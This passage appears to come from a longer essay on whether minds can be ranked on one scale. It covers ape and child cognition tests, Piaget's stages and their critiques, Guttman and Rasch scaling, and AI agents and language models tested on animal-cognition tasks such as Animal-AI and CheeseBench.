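### Apes and toddlers

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) later reported the kind of reversal that cannot fit on a single scale. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. None had taken the tests before, and each spent three to five hours on them over several days. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as space, quantity and cause. Others were social and involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, or working out what someone intended.

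The researchers wanted to know whether humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes. If so, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a reward after an unseen move | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Finding a reward after its container changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
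| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Even on the physical tasks, there were large differences in both directions. For example, three times as many chimpanzees as children managed to use the stick. Averaging the two domains would give 71 for the children, 52 for the chimpanzees and 46 for the orangutans, but that ranking would not show that the chimpanzees did better with the stick.

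The same percentage can mean different things on different tasks, because guessing would earn a third or a half of the marks on some and nothing on others. Humans also designed and gave the tests, but the apes were bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects, so shyness is unlikely to explain the apes' low social scores. Herrmann and colleagues accept that different tests might have given different results. They also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which is another reversal.

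The chimpanzees in the study were ten years old on average, and some were as old as 21, so it would be misleading to say that a chimpanzee has the physical understanding of a child of two and a half. Wobber and colleagues (2014), who gave 14 cognitive tasks to young children, chimpanzees and bonobos, cite earlier findings that humans and other apes are much more alike in abilities that emerge in the first few months than in those that emerge later. This pattern is more consistent with two paths that start close together and then separate than with a single path on which the chimpanzee stops early.

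### Self-control in 36 species

A ranking might work if it covered only one ability. MacLean and colleagues tried this in 2014 with self-control, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the first, an animal repeatedly found food in one place and then watched the experimenter move it to another, and going back to the old place was an error. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then substituted a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the open end again instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall.

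Great apes scored highest on the cylinder task. Across the whole sample, absolute brain size was the best predictor of success. Animals with more varied diets also did better, especially among primates, but living in large groups made little difference.

The link with brain size weakened as researchers tested more species. The original sample had included few birds, and in 2016 *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reported that these birds matched the apes on the cylinder task with far smaller brains. In 2018 *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* added cats to the top group and found that the size of the apparatus affected scores. Parrots did poorly on the task, although they are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers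 whether the task is a poor measure of motor self-regulation.

Results from the two tasks also do not agree very well. A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, found that only monkeys and apes did better than guessing on the moved-food task, and that the relationship between brain size and scores held only within that group. It included only three bird species, so it is weak evidence about birds in general. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the original database but disputes that the results reveal how self-control evolved. The term "self-control" can describe both not reaching into a transparent wall and saving for later, although these are very different behaviors.

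### Piaget's test for hidden objects

Piaget had earlier used much the same test as the moved-food task on infants. He took the same mistake as a sign that the child did not yet fully understand hidden objects. MacLean and colleagues took it as a failure to hold back a habit, and the error alone is not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

Piaget divided the development of object permanence into six small stages, all within the first two years of life and so within the sensorimotor stage of his larger theory. The ages here are for human infants and come from *Where's the cookie?*, a 2018 study of monkeys.

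| Stage | What the infant can do | Usual age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Comes to follow moving objects, but does not search for hidden ones | |
| 3 | Retrieves an object that is partly covered | |
| 4 | Finds a fully hidden object, but looks in the old place after it moves | 8–12 months |
| 5 | Finds an object after watching it go to several hiding places | 12–18 months |
| 6 | Finds an object that moved while out of sight | 18–24 months |

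Authors draw the borders between stages slightly differently. For instance, *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* (Cornero and Clayton, 2024) puts the habit of looking for an object in its previous hiding place in the first part of Stage 5.

For Stage 6, the experimenter puts a toy in a cup, carries the cup behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there and brings the cup out empty. The child has to work out that the toy is behind the screen. Researchers have tested many animals on versions of this task. According to *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, there is evidence of Stages 4 and 5 in adult primates, birds, hoofed animals, marine mammals, dogs and cats. Far fewer species have passed Stage 6. The evidence is strongest for great apes, though they struggle when the experimenter takes the cup to two boxes that are not next to each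 other. Results for monkeys are mixed. *Horses Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks* reported in 2020 that horses do not reach Stage 6. In 2024, *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* reported that this bird species passes.

Dogs have been harder to place. In 1993 Gagnon and Doré reported that dogs could pass the Stage 6 test. Later experiments suggested that the dogs may have been taking a shortcut, using cues from where the empty container and the experimenter ended up. Dogs also did no better than guessing in a related test, in which the experimenter hid a treat in one of two identical containers at the ends of a beam and then turned the beam through half a circle.

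The half-turn is an odd test, though, because the scene looks the same afterwards, but an empty container stands where the full one was. Experimenters therefore tried several versions with 34 pet dogs. When nothing moved after the dogs saw a treat hidden, they found it 94 per cent of the time. They also found it after a quarter-turn, which left neither container where the other had been, and when the beam stayed still and their owners led them round it, even through a half-circle. They failed when a screen blocked their view of the quarter-turn, so they had not been finding the treat by smell. Children of two and a half and several species of great ape also have trouble with half-turns, so the dogs' failure is weak evidence of a less developed mind.

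*Now You See It, Now You Don't* concludes that dogs can understand an invisible displacement in which the container moves. If so, dogs do not fail this kind of task, but passing it doesn't quite place them at Piaget's Stage 6. A dog watching the beam can follow the right container all the way, whereas a child doing Piaget's test has to infer that the toy came out of the cup behind the screen. Herrmann and colleagues found that toddlers did better than chimpanzees when the reward made an unseen move, but chimpanzees did better when its container changed place. So even within one small domain, two tasks that look like successive steps may not belong on the same scale.

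### Testing a new kind of subject

Piaget's tasks have held up better than the single ladder of species because several of them build on one another. Tracking an object that is moved out of sight requires the same abilities as finding a covered object, plus one more inference. If an animal passes the easier test and fails the harder one, and control conditions rule out the container, the experimenter and the smell of the food as explanations, a researcher can say quite precisely where in the sequence it stopped. But the result applies only to hidden objects. An adult horse that stops at Stage 5 does not have the mind of a 15-month-old child, and nobody would use its score to predict how it behaves in a herd.

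The same limits apply to any new subject, including a machine. Researchers can give it an ordered set of tasks in one domain, check that its failures reflect the ability being tested, and then repeat the process in other domains. This produces an ability profile with a separate position for each domain. To combine those positions into one rank, someone would have to decide how much weight to give using a stick relative to copying a demonstration, and the experiments with apes and children don't establish those weights.

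## What makes a sequence of abilities a sequence of stages?

Nearly everyone accepts that older children do better than younger ones on most tests of thinking. A stage theory also claims that children's thinking changes in kind as they grow. Penn State's *Does Cognitive Development Progress Through Distinct Stages?* discusses whether a child's mind develops more like a pine tree, which gets a little wider every year, or a ladybug, which starts as a larva and turns into a different kind of creature. One could divide the tree's growth into stages of ten centimetres each, but the borders would be arbitrary.

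Piaget thought the borders between his four stages were real. In his theory, the stages come in a fixed order, thinking within each stage shares a common form, and each stage builds on the earlier ones and absorbs them. Change should also come in spurts, with calmer periods between them.

Psychologists argued for years without agreeing on what would count as a stage. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, credit John Flavell's 1971 analysis, among others, with making the criteria clearer. Fischer and Bullock conclude that children do not develop in stages as traditionally defined. Children change gradually, at different rates in different areas, and not all in the same way.

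### Describing and explaining

Brainerd (1978) argued in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* that Piaget's stages describe children's behaviour without explaining it. His example was a mother who asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb and is told that he is in the oral stage. If the only sign of the oral stage is that babies put things in their mouths, this answer just repeats what she has already noticed. For a stage to explain behaviour, researchers have to propose a cause that they can measure separately from the behaviour. Brainerd thought a 1929 account of salamander embryos might qualify. It linked five stages of movement, from simple muscle contractions to swimming, to changes in the nervous system that a biologist could observe directly.

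Piaget proposed five signs of a real stage. Brainerd argued that three of them lead to the same prediction, that abilities appear in a fixed order everywhere. The other two are that each stage has its own mental structure and that development alternates between rapid change and stability.

Sometimes the tests guarantee a fixed order, which makes the order weak evidence of stages. Multiplying whole numbers means adding the same number repeatedly, so a child who can multiply can also add. If a child passed a multiplication test but failed an addition test, a researcher would reasonably conclude that one of the tests was faulty. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence, in which each task consists of the one before it plus something new. Such an order can hold all over the world without a biological timetable. For example, people always learn multiplication before calculus, even though they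 learn both from other people.

In many of Piaget's sequences, the later ability requires the earlier one. For example, a child has to be able to match two rows of counters one to one before understanding that the rows still match after someone spreads one of them out. The hidden-object tests used with animals have the same design, so the order in which animals pass them is weak evidence that an animal's mind passes through stages.

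Piaget's claim about mental structures has a different problem. In one of his tasks, a snail shell sits on a strip of cardboard. The snail and the cardboard can each move towards or away from a line on the table, and the child has to work out the combined result. Piaget described the problem using four operations: change nothing, reverse the snail, reverse the cardboard, or reverse both. Doing any of the reversals twice brings back the starting position, and doing two different ones has the same effect as doing the third. Mathematicians call this structure the Klein four-group. Children do not solve the snail problem until adolescence, so Piaget assigned the structure to the formal operational stage and used it to explain why younger children fail.

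Brainerd pointed out that the same structure describes a much easier task. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes the usual test of number conservation, in which a child sees ten red checkers lined up with ten blue ones. The experimenter then changes the length of one row and asks whether the two still have the same number. Either row can get longer or shorter, so it is again possible to reverse the change in one row, the other, both or neither. But children pass this test at seven or eight, well before adolescence. If the Klein four-group were what made the snail problem hard, the checkers test should be just as hard.

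That leaves the alternation of spurts and calm, which Brainerd considered the best potential evidence. If many abilities appeared suddenly at about the same age, they would probably have a common cause, even if nobody knew what it was. Piaget's collaborator Bärbel Inhelder suggested that concrete operational abilities are absent before five or six and virtually all present by eight, but Brainerd found that they appear over a much longer period. Children can put things in order of size while in the preoperational stage. They conserve number and length fairly early, amounts somewhat later and area very late. Some do not understand until the age of formal operations that a bunch of flowers must contain at least as many flowers as roses.

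### Uneven mastery

Psychologists use the term horizontal décalage for a delay between tasks that children should master at the same time. In the standard example, an experimenter reshapes one of two balls of clay. Children usually understand first that the amount of clay has not changed, then that the weight has not, and only later that the two pieces would displace the same volume of water. In Piaget's theory all three answers depend on the same mental structure, so a child who has it should be able to give all three.

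Piaget's explanation was that some objects resist the child's thinking more than others. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, generally defends the idea of stages but finds this unsatisfactory, because it doesn't explain how objects resist. It also makes the theory harder to test, since resistance could account for any delay.

Cultural comparisons make this unevenness harder to attribute to difficult materials. In 1975 Pierre Dasen gave Piaget's tasks to Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children and to children of the Ebrié, a farming people in Ivory Coast. The Inuit and Aboriginal children acquired spatial concepts sooner than the Ebrié children, who generally acquired conservation sooner. Dasen related this to how their communities lived, since hunters need to find their way over long distances and farmers need to store and exchange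 food. An Inuit child could therefore be in the concrete operational stage on spatial tasks but not on conservation tasks, and an Ebrié child of the same age could show the reverse, so neither group is ahead overall.

Training studies raise a similar doubt. Winstanley reports that children trained on one kind of task improve on it but not on other tasks that supposedly share its structure. If training had given them a new form of thinking, they should have improved on those other tasks too. The children may instead have learned a narrow trick, and the structure itself may be harder to teach. But poor correlations between tasks from the same stage do not depend on training, and Barrouillet (2015), in *Theories of cognitive development*, lists them as another reason many psychologists gave up on Piaget's logical structures.

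### Several strategies at once

Stage theories also tend to assume that a child uses one method for a given kind of problem and later replaces it with a better one. For about 15 years, psychologists believed that six- and seven-year-olds did simple addition by counting up from the larger number. To add 3 and 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". The evidence seemed good, because children took longer as the smaller number increased, as they would if they were counting up.

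Siegler reports in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that he also asked children how they had got each answer. They described five strategies, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36 per cent of trials. When Siegler averaged all the trials, the results still looked as if every child was using that strategy.

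Children's accounts of their own thinking might be unreliable, so Siegler checked them against the timings. On trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number explained 86 per cent of the variation in their times. On trials where they reported another strategy, it always explained less than 40 per cent. The children apparently described their strategies fairly accurately.

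Siegler and Eric Jenkins then followed nine children aged four and five who did not yet know this strategy. The children did seven problems a day for about 30 sessions, and seven of the nine discovered it, some in the first week and others near the end. When the researchers introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one, use of the new strategy rose within two sessions from 15 to 65 per cent of the trials that involved counting. A researcher who tested the children only before and after these problems could have mistaken their effect for a new stage.

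Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports that Siegler calls this pattern "overlapping waves". Several strategies coexist at any age, and the better ones gradually become more common. Children can even show two strategies at once on a single problem. Alibali cites studies in which children explained a problem one way in words while indicating another with their hands.

### What survives of stages

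Neo-Piagetian psychologists, including Robbie Case, Kurt Fischer and Andreas Demetriou, kept the idea of stages but changed the explanation of what unifies them. Demetriou has since applied his theory to language models. Case attributed the stages to growth in working memory, the amount of information a child can keep in mind and use at once. His account improves on Piaget's because researchers can measure working memory with separate tests, which meets Brainerd's demand for an independent cause. It also allows for uneven mastery. Working memory limits what a child can do, but two children with the same limit may have had very different practice.

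Fischer and Bullock find reasonable support for four broad reorganisations, which they call levels, between the ages of 4 and 18. At about four, children start to relate two ideas, such as what they can see and what someone else can see. Concrete operations follow at six or seven. At 10 to 12, children begin to use general definitions and reason about hypothetical cases, and at 14 to 16 they relate one abstract idea to another. These ages apply to middle-class children in Western cultures. Fischer and Bullock propose that a spurt in development and a temporary drop in a child's consistency across tasks are signs of a new level. They admit that most studies of schoolchildren did not specify what would count as a new level.

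They also suggest that people who disagree about whether development is universal may be describing it at different levels of detail. Suppose a boy playing with dolls first understands the father's role, then also the mother's, and finally how the two interact. A girl starts with the mother instead. The children's sequences differ if we record which roles they understand, but are identical if we record only the number of roles and whether the child relates them.

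The general description may capture something important about how children learn, but almost any two children will match if the description is vague enough. A claim that all children pass through the same levels is therefore only as informative as the rules for assigning behaviour to a level, and researchers need to fix those rules before they observe the children.

Psychologists have continued to disagree about how much of Piaget's account to keep. Lourenço (1998), in *Além de Piaget?*, argues that psychologists should get beyond the standard interpretation of Piaget's work before they move beyond Piaget. Flavell concluded in 1982 that development might look more stage-like "if only we knew how and where to look". For instance, he suggested that a child's thinking may be more even in everyday life than in formal tests. Fischer himself came to give stages a modest role. In *Do Stages Belong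 at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, he and two colleagues call stages descriptions of phenomena and want a theory built around principles that explain and predict.

There is wide support for the weaker claim that children acquire simple abilities first and build complex ones on them, whether or not development has distinct stages. Luo, Li and Deng (2025) defend this view in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*. They accept that even many neo-Piagetians have given up the word "stage", mainly because studies found inconsistent ages for the stages. They also claim that lacking the simple abilities makes a learner's complex ones fragile.

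The weaker claim still needs a definition of "simple". If an ability counts as simple because children acquire it early, then "simple before complex" is true by definition. A researcher could instead count the steps in a task or the pieces of information it requires, and then check whether children master the simpler tasks first. Even then, one ability might come before another without supporting it. Most babies crawl before they talk, but crawling isn't part of talking. To show that one ability supports another, researchers would have to strengthen the first and see whether the second improves.

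### How to test for an order

The social scientist Louis Guttman devised a way to test for a fixed order. Suppose researchers give children four conservation tasks and expect them to master number first, then amount, then weight, then volume. Each child passes or fails each task, so 16 patterns are possible. Only five fit the order: passing none, only number, number and amount, everything except volume, or all four. A child who passes weight but fails amount does not fit the order.

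Real results are seldom perfect, so researchers count errors. An error is an answer that would have to change for a child's pattern to fit. The table shows invented results for ten children.

| Number | Amount | Weight | Volume | Children | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 | 0 |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 2 | 0 |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 | 0 |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1 | 0 |
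| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 | 0 |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 2 | 2 |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1 | 1 |

The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the number of errors divided by the number of responses. Ten children gave 40 responses with 3 errors, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/40 = 0.925. Researchers usually require at least 0.90.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because coin tosses would give a coefficient of about 0.80. If children passed or failed each task by chance in this way, all 16 patterns would be equally common. Five would need no changes, nine would need one and two would need two, making 13 errors in 64 responses. The useful range is therefore roughly from 0.80 to 1, and a researcher who chooses the order after seeing the results can raise the lower end further.

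The coefficient also doesn't show why three children broke the order. They may have learned the tasks in a different order, or they may have guessed well on one task or lost concentration on another. Dasen, quoted by Winstanley, summarizes the research as showing that the delay between kinds of conservation appears in group averages but not in every child. An average order is enough to show what most children learn first, but anyone who claims the order has no exceptions must explain each child who seems to break it.

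*Socialization, Logical Reasoning, and Concept Development in the Child* applied Guttman's method to children's understanding of money long before the dispute over stages reached its height. It tested whether children reach each level of understanding only after passing through all the simpler ones.

The Rasch model allows for luck. It gives each person an ability, θ, and each test item a difficulty, δ, on the same scale. The chance that the person gets the item right is e^(θ−δ)/(1+e^(θ−δ)), where e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. It is about 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 27 per cent when it is one unit below.

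In this model, an item that is harder for one person is harder for everyone. But a child can still pass a hard item and fail an easy one by chance. If two items are one unit apart in difficulty, the model predicts that about 27 per cent of the children who pass exactly one of them will pass the harder one, however able they are. Exceptions at about that rate are compatible with a single order of difficulty. If they were much more common in one group of children than in another, the two groups would probably not share the same order.

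*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, using scores based on this type of scoring model. The test chose harder or easier items for each child, so percentages correct would have been misleading, since two children could both get 60 per cent right on very different questions. The scoring model accounts for the difficulty of the questions and for guessing. For mental rotation, the researchers used a version in which some items distinguish more sharply than others between weak and strong children. In that version the order of difficulty can change with ability, so a fixed order has to be checked rather than assumed.

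Neither a high coefficient nor a good fit to the Rasch model is evidence of stages. A high jumper who can clear 1.5 metres can normally clear 1.4 and 1.3, so results at different heights would form an excellent Guttman scale. But jumpers don't pass through a 1.4-metre stage with its own way of jumping. In the Rasch model, likewise, the chance of success rises smoothly with ability.

If children moved abruptly from failing to passing, test scores should form two clusters with few children in between, and a child tested repeatedly should improve suddenly. Researchers have found two clusters on some tests of conservation and classification. But a sudden improvement on one task may only mean that the child has discovered a good method for that task. A general stage would require the same children to improve suddenly on many different tasks at about the same time, and the evidence on uneven mastery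 counts against that.

### Ages that depend on the test

Even when psychologists agree on the order in which abilities appear, they may disagree on the ages. On Piaget's search tests, infants usually start to find fully hidden objects at 8 to 12 months. But LibreTexts' *Piaget's Theory Evaluation and Critique* reports that in 1985 Adele Diamond found earlier success with shorter waits. Six-month-olds could find the object after up to two seconds, and seven-month-olds after up to four. The younger infants may have failed longer tests because they forgot where the object was or could not hold back from reaching, even if they understood that it still existed.

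Tests that measure looking instead of reaching suggest even earlier ages for object permanence. In 1987 Renée Baillargeon showed infants a screen that seemed to swing back through the space occupied by a hidden box. Infants of four and a half months, and some a month younger, looked longer at this than when the screen stopped at the box. She concluded that they knew the box was still there. Critics replied that the infants may simply have preferred to watch the larger movement. The same machine, if credited with object permanence, could be placed at the level of a four-month-old or an eight-month-old, depending on which test one accepts.

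Results also depend on the materials used. In 1967 Jacques Mehler and Thomas Bever showed children aged two to four two rows of four clay pellets, then added two pellets to one row and squeezed it until it was shorter than the other. The youngest children correctly pointed to the row of six as having more. Slightly older children did worse, and the ability seemed to return at around four. When the researchers used sweets and let children take the row they wanted to eat, the dip disappeared. Piaget objected that adding objects made this a different test from conservation, and Mehler and Bever agreed. Still, the dip is awkward for any scale on which children are supposed to keep an ability once they have passed a test for it.

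Researchers have a similar disagreement about false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can predict what a person with a false belief will do. Early studies suggested a sharp change in early childhood, but Barrouillet notes that later researchers reported success in infants and toddlers on versions that did not require an explicit answer. It is unclear whether these children understood beliefs or the two kinds of test measure different things.

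Sometimes the finding itself does not replicate. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, infants as young as six months preferred the helper in the 2007 puppet study, but the replication across 37 laboratories did not find this preference. Infants may still judge others in ways that this puppet show does not reveal. But anyone who had placed "prefers those who help" at six months on a developmental scale would now have to remove it or find better evidence, and would have to reconsider every comparison they had made between machines and infants on that ability.

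## How do AI agents do on tests built for animals?

Most tests of animal cognition need no language. The animal moves around, looks for food and sometimes pushes or pulls something, so a computer program that controls a body in a simulated space can take much the same test. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) presented a simulated arena in which researchers can rebuild these tests. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) described an updated version in a paper with the same main title.

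### The arena

The arena is a fenced square, 40 units on each side. An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, steers a ball one unit wide through it. The ball can roll forwards or backwards and turn, and the agent sees only what is in front of the ball. Green and yellow balls are food and add points. Red balls and patches of red floor take points away and end the test. The score also falls slowly throughout the test, which gives the agent a reason to hurry, as hunger does for a laboratory animal.

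The rest of the apparatus consists of walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes and blocks. In a radial maze, the experimenter puts food at the end of several arms and sees whether the agent returns to arms it has already emptied. In a detour task, the food is behind a transparent wall, which resembles the transparent cylinder that researchers gave to 36 species. To test object permanence, the experimenter can turn the lights out while the food rolls behind a wall. In a tool-use task, pushing one block knocks the food free and pushing another knocks it onto the red floor. Unlike the written versions of Piaget's tasks, these tests require the agent to go and find the food.

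### Hidden tasks

The researchers launched the arena with a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. They designed 300 tasks in ten levels, with three slight variants of each task, for a total of 900 tests. Developers could train their agents in the arena with all its objects, but the organisers kept the tasks secret until the competition ended. More than 60 agents entered. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn points.

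Beyret and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows why it matters to keep tests secret. They trained one agent on simple mazes of two-by-two rooms and another in arenas with randomly placed walls, then tested both on four types of maze.

| Test | Agent trained on two-by-two mazes | Agent trained on scattered walls |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two maze | 99% | 64% |
| Three-by-three maze | 78% | 70% |
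| Scrambled maze | 55% | 53% |
| Circular maze | 41% | 39% |

The first agent was 35 points ahead on the kind of maze it had practised on but only 2 points ahead on the circular one. Anyone who had tested only two-by-two mazes would have thought it far better at finding its way. Animal researchers have the same concern, and usually want to know what an animal does the first time it is put in a maze. Hidden tasks prevent developers from training on the test, but an agent can still find a shortcut in a task it has never seen, so researchers also need control conditions.

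### Children against the 2019 agents

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) compared 30 of the competition's agents with 52 children aged six to ten. They picked four tasks from each level, mostly at random, and turned them into an online game. After a two-minute video and some practice, the children played at home with the arrow keys. The children had twice as long as the agents for each task, because five adults in a pilot study could not finish several tasks within the agents' time limits.

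On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents earned 34 per cent. The gap varied greatly by level.

| Level | Example of a task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Fetch food in an open arena | No significant difference |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better arm of a Y-shaped maze | No significant difference |
| 3. Obstacles | Go round a transparent barrier | Children ahead; no agent passed on average |
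| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching the red floor | Children ahead |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Work out where food must be from where it is not | Children ahead |
| 6. Generalisation | Earlier tasks with new colours or shapes | Children ahead; no agent passed on average |
| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going when the lights go out | Children ahead |
| 8. Object permanence | Find food that went behind a wall | Children ahead; no agent passed on average |
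| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | Children ahead; no agent passed on average |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use a block as a tool to get food | Children ahead; no agent passed on average |

The agents' mistakes are more informative than their total scores. The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, both ran into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food they could see behind it. Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but failed when the agent started there instead. A child who understands that you have to go round a fence would have little trouble with that change, so the agent had probably learned something narrower.

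Trrrrr and ironbar had almost the same total score, which put both at the 22nd percentile of the children, but they succeeded on different tasks. In two of the tasks, waiting would bring more food. Ironbar succeeded only on the one with the lights on, and Trrrrr only on the one with periods of darkness. If either had a general ability to wait for a larger reward, it should have done reasonably well on both. The agents also had an advantage in the dark, since they received their speed as numbers while children had to read it from the screen.

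Both groups did badly at tool use. At least six children solved every task, but the average child failed the ones that required hooking food out of a red zone. Human infants can pull a string to get a reward at about 42 weeks, but the game has no "pull" action, and the hook is so large that the player can't see all of it at once. Taken at face value, the children's results would place a ten-year-old below a baby, so an agent's failure on the same tasks is weak evidence that it does not understand tools.

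### Did older children do better?

The researchers had hoped to find agents that did better than six-year-olds but worse than seven-year-olds. This would require children's scores to rise with age, and they did not clearly do so. In the main analysis, no age group did significantly better than another. A second analysis, which made stronger statistical assumptions, found significant differences between nine-year-olds and both six- and eight-year-olds, but not between six- and ten-year-olds.

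If six- and ten-year-olds do about equally well on a test, we cannot use its scores to tell which of them an agent resembles. The groups were small, with only seven six-year-olds, so the study may have missed a modest effect of age. The children's results were more closely related to how often they played video games with a joystick than to their age. The equivalent experience for an agent is practice in the arena, but the researchers knew little about how the developers had trained their agents.

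Some evidence also suggests that the two groups found different things difficult. The children's average scores fell steeply from level 1 to level 10, while the agents' scores had no significant relationship with the level. One scale can describe both groups only if they share an order of difficulty, as the Rasch model assumes. The evidence is not conclusive, because the children played the levels in order and may have got tired, and the two best agents tended to do worse at higher levels.

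### Newer agents in the arena

Dreamer-v3, a newer reinforcement-learning agent that had achieved state-of-the-art results in the game Minecraft, did not beat the 2019 winners. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained it for 25 million steps. Its training included one variant of each of the 300 tasks, a third of the test. It would have finished 25th out of 64 in the competition, whose entrants had seen none of the tasks.

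A program that followed a few hand-written rules, such as heading for any food it detected, would have finished 27th. It was competitive on the lights-out level, which is meant to test whether an agent keeps a model of its surroundings. A task's label is a hypothesis about what the task measures, and a simple program's success on it is good evidence that the hypothesis should be revised.

The researchers also trained an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. That agent would have finished 61st, one place behind an agent that acted at random. But Trrrrr and ironbar, which came first and second, were customised versions of PPO, each with its own training. A score in the arena therefore applies to a particular trained agent, and it would make little sense to give PPO itself an age or an animal equivalent.

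In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) put language models in the arena. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks the children had played, three times each. A model received a picture and wrote short commands, such as turning 90 degrees or going forward ten steps. After the ball moved, the model received another picture.

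The models completed some tasks in the first two levels and an occasional one in levels 5, 6 and 8. Children did better on every level, and the models never did better than the competition's ten best agents. In the first three levels, showing the models a worked example of a simple game made no consistent difference.

The models had clumsier controls than the children. They often lined up almost correctly with the food, rolled just past it and had to turn round. A model that turned halfway round saw only the final view, so it could miss food it had turned past. It could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, and it started each task afresh, while the children could learn over all 40 tasks. But the instructions told the models that transparent walls were solid and that food might be behind them, which revealed part of what some tasks test.

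Mecattaf and colleagues accept that the difficulty of steering may have mattered more than the reasoning on some tasks. Their results are evidence that three models from 2024 could not do what children do using these controls. They are much weaker evidence about what those models understood, and little evidence about later models, which have improved a great deal.

### Rodent tasks in text

More recent models have done far better on a test that uses text instead of a simulated world. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine standard experiments on rats and mice into small maps made of keyboard characters. A model can move forward, turn left or right, or stay put, and it can keep notes of up to 500 characters. The instructions don't state the goal of any task, so the model has to work it out from rewards and penalties, somewhat as a rat does.

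| Test taker | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Rodents (estimate) | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model with public weights | 68.0% |
| Random actions | 38.0% |
| A simple reinforcement-learning program | 31.2% |

No rodent took these tests, so the table doesn't establish that Claude Opus 4.7 ranks just above a rat. Bugaud estimated each rodent figure from published learning curves, often by converting a different kind of measurement, such as the length of a swimming path, into a pass rate. The figures describe animals after several training sessions and are meant only as rough reference points. For one task, the estimate of 70 per cent comes from rats that had exercised, while sedentary rats reached about 53 per cent.

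Converting a task to text can also change what it measures. In the Morris water maze, a rat swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and on later trials it has to remember where the platform was. In the text version, the platform appears on the map as a symbol. A program that looked for the symbol and computed a route to it succeeded every time, so a model's success is poor evidence of spatial memory.

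The scoring favours the models too. Each model attempted every task in three formats, and its average uses the best format for each task. With only the standard overhead map, the averages would be roughly 5 to 15 points lower, which could put Claude Opus 4.7 on either side of the rodent estimate. In separate trials, one smaller model scored from 20 to 57 per cent depending on settings such as how many past moves it could see and how many actions it had to choose at a time.

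The individual tasks do show large differences among the models. In the radial maze, Claude Opus 4.7 found all the food on every trial, while the best model with public weights succeeded 10 per cent of the time. The order was different in the shuttle box, where a signal warns the animal to cross to the other side before it gets a shock. Most of the leading commercial models succeeded only 10 to 40 per cent of the time, while a version of Qwen with public weights reached 95 per cent. The simple learning program, which failed every maze, reached 100. These reversals make it hard to rank the models on a single scale, just as the results with sticks and demonstrations made it hard to rank apes and toddlers.

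### Measuring abilities separately

Most tasks require several abilities at once, so a failure is hard to interpret. Suppose an agent sees food disappear behind one of three walls and doesn't fetch it. It may lack object permanence, have forgotten which wall it was, or be unable to climb the ramp on the way. If it does well on other tasks that involve difficult routes and on tasks that require memory, a lack of object permanence becomes the likely explanation.

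*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a statistical method. A researcher first records what each task demands, such as how far away the food is, and then writes a description, called a measurement layout, of how those demands and the agent's abilities should combine to produce success or failure. A computer then uses the agent's results to infer the abilities that would best explain them.

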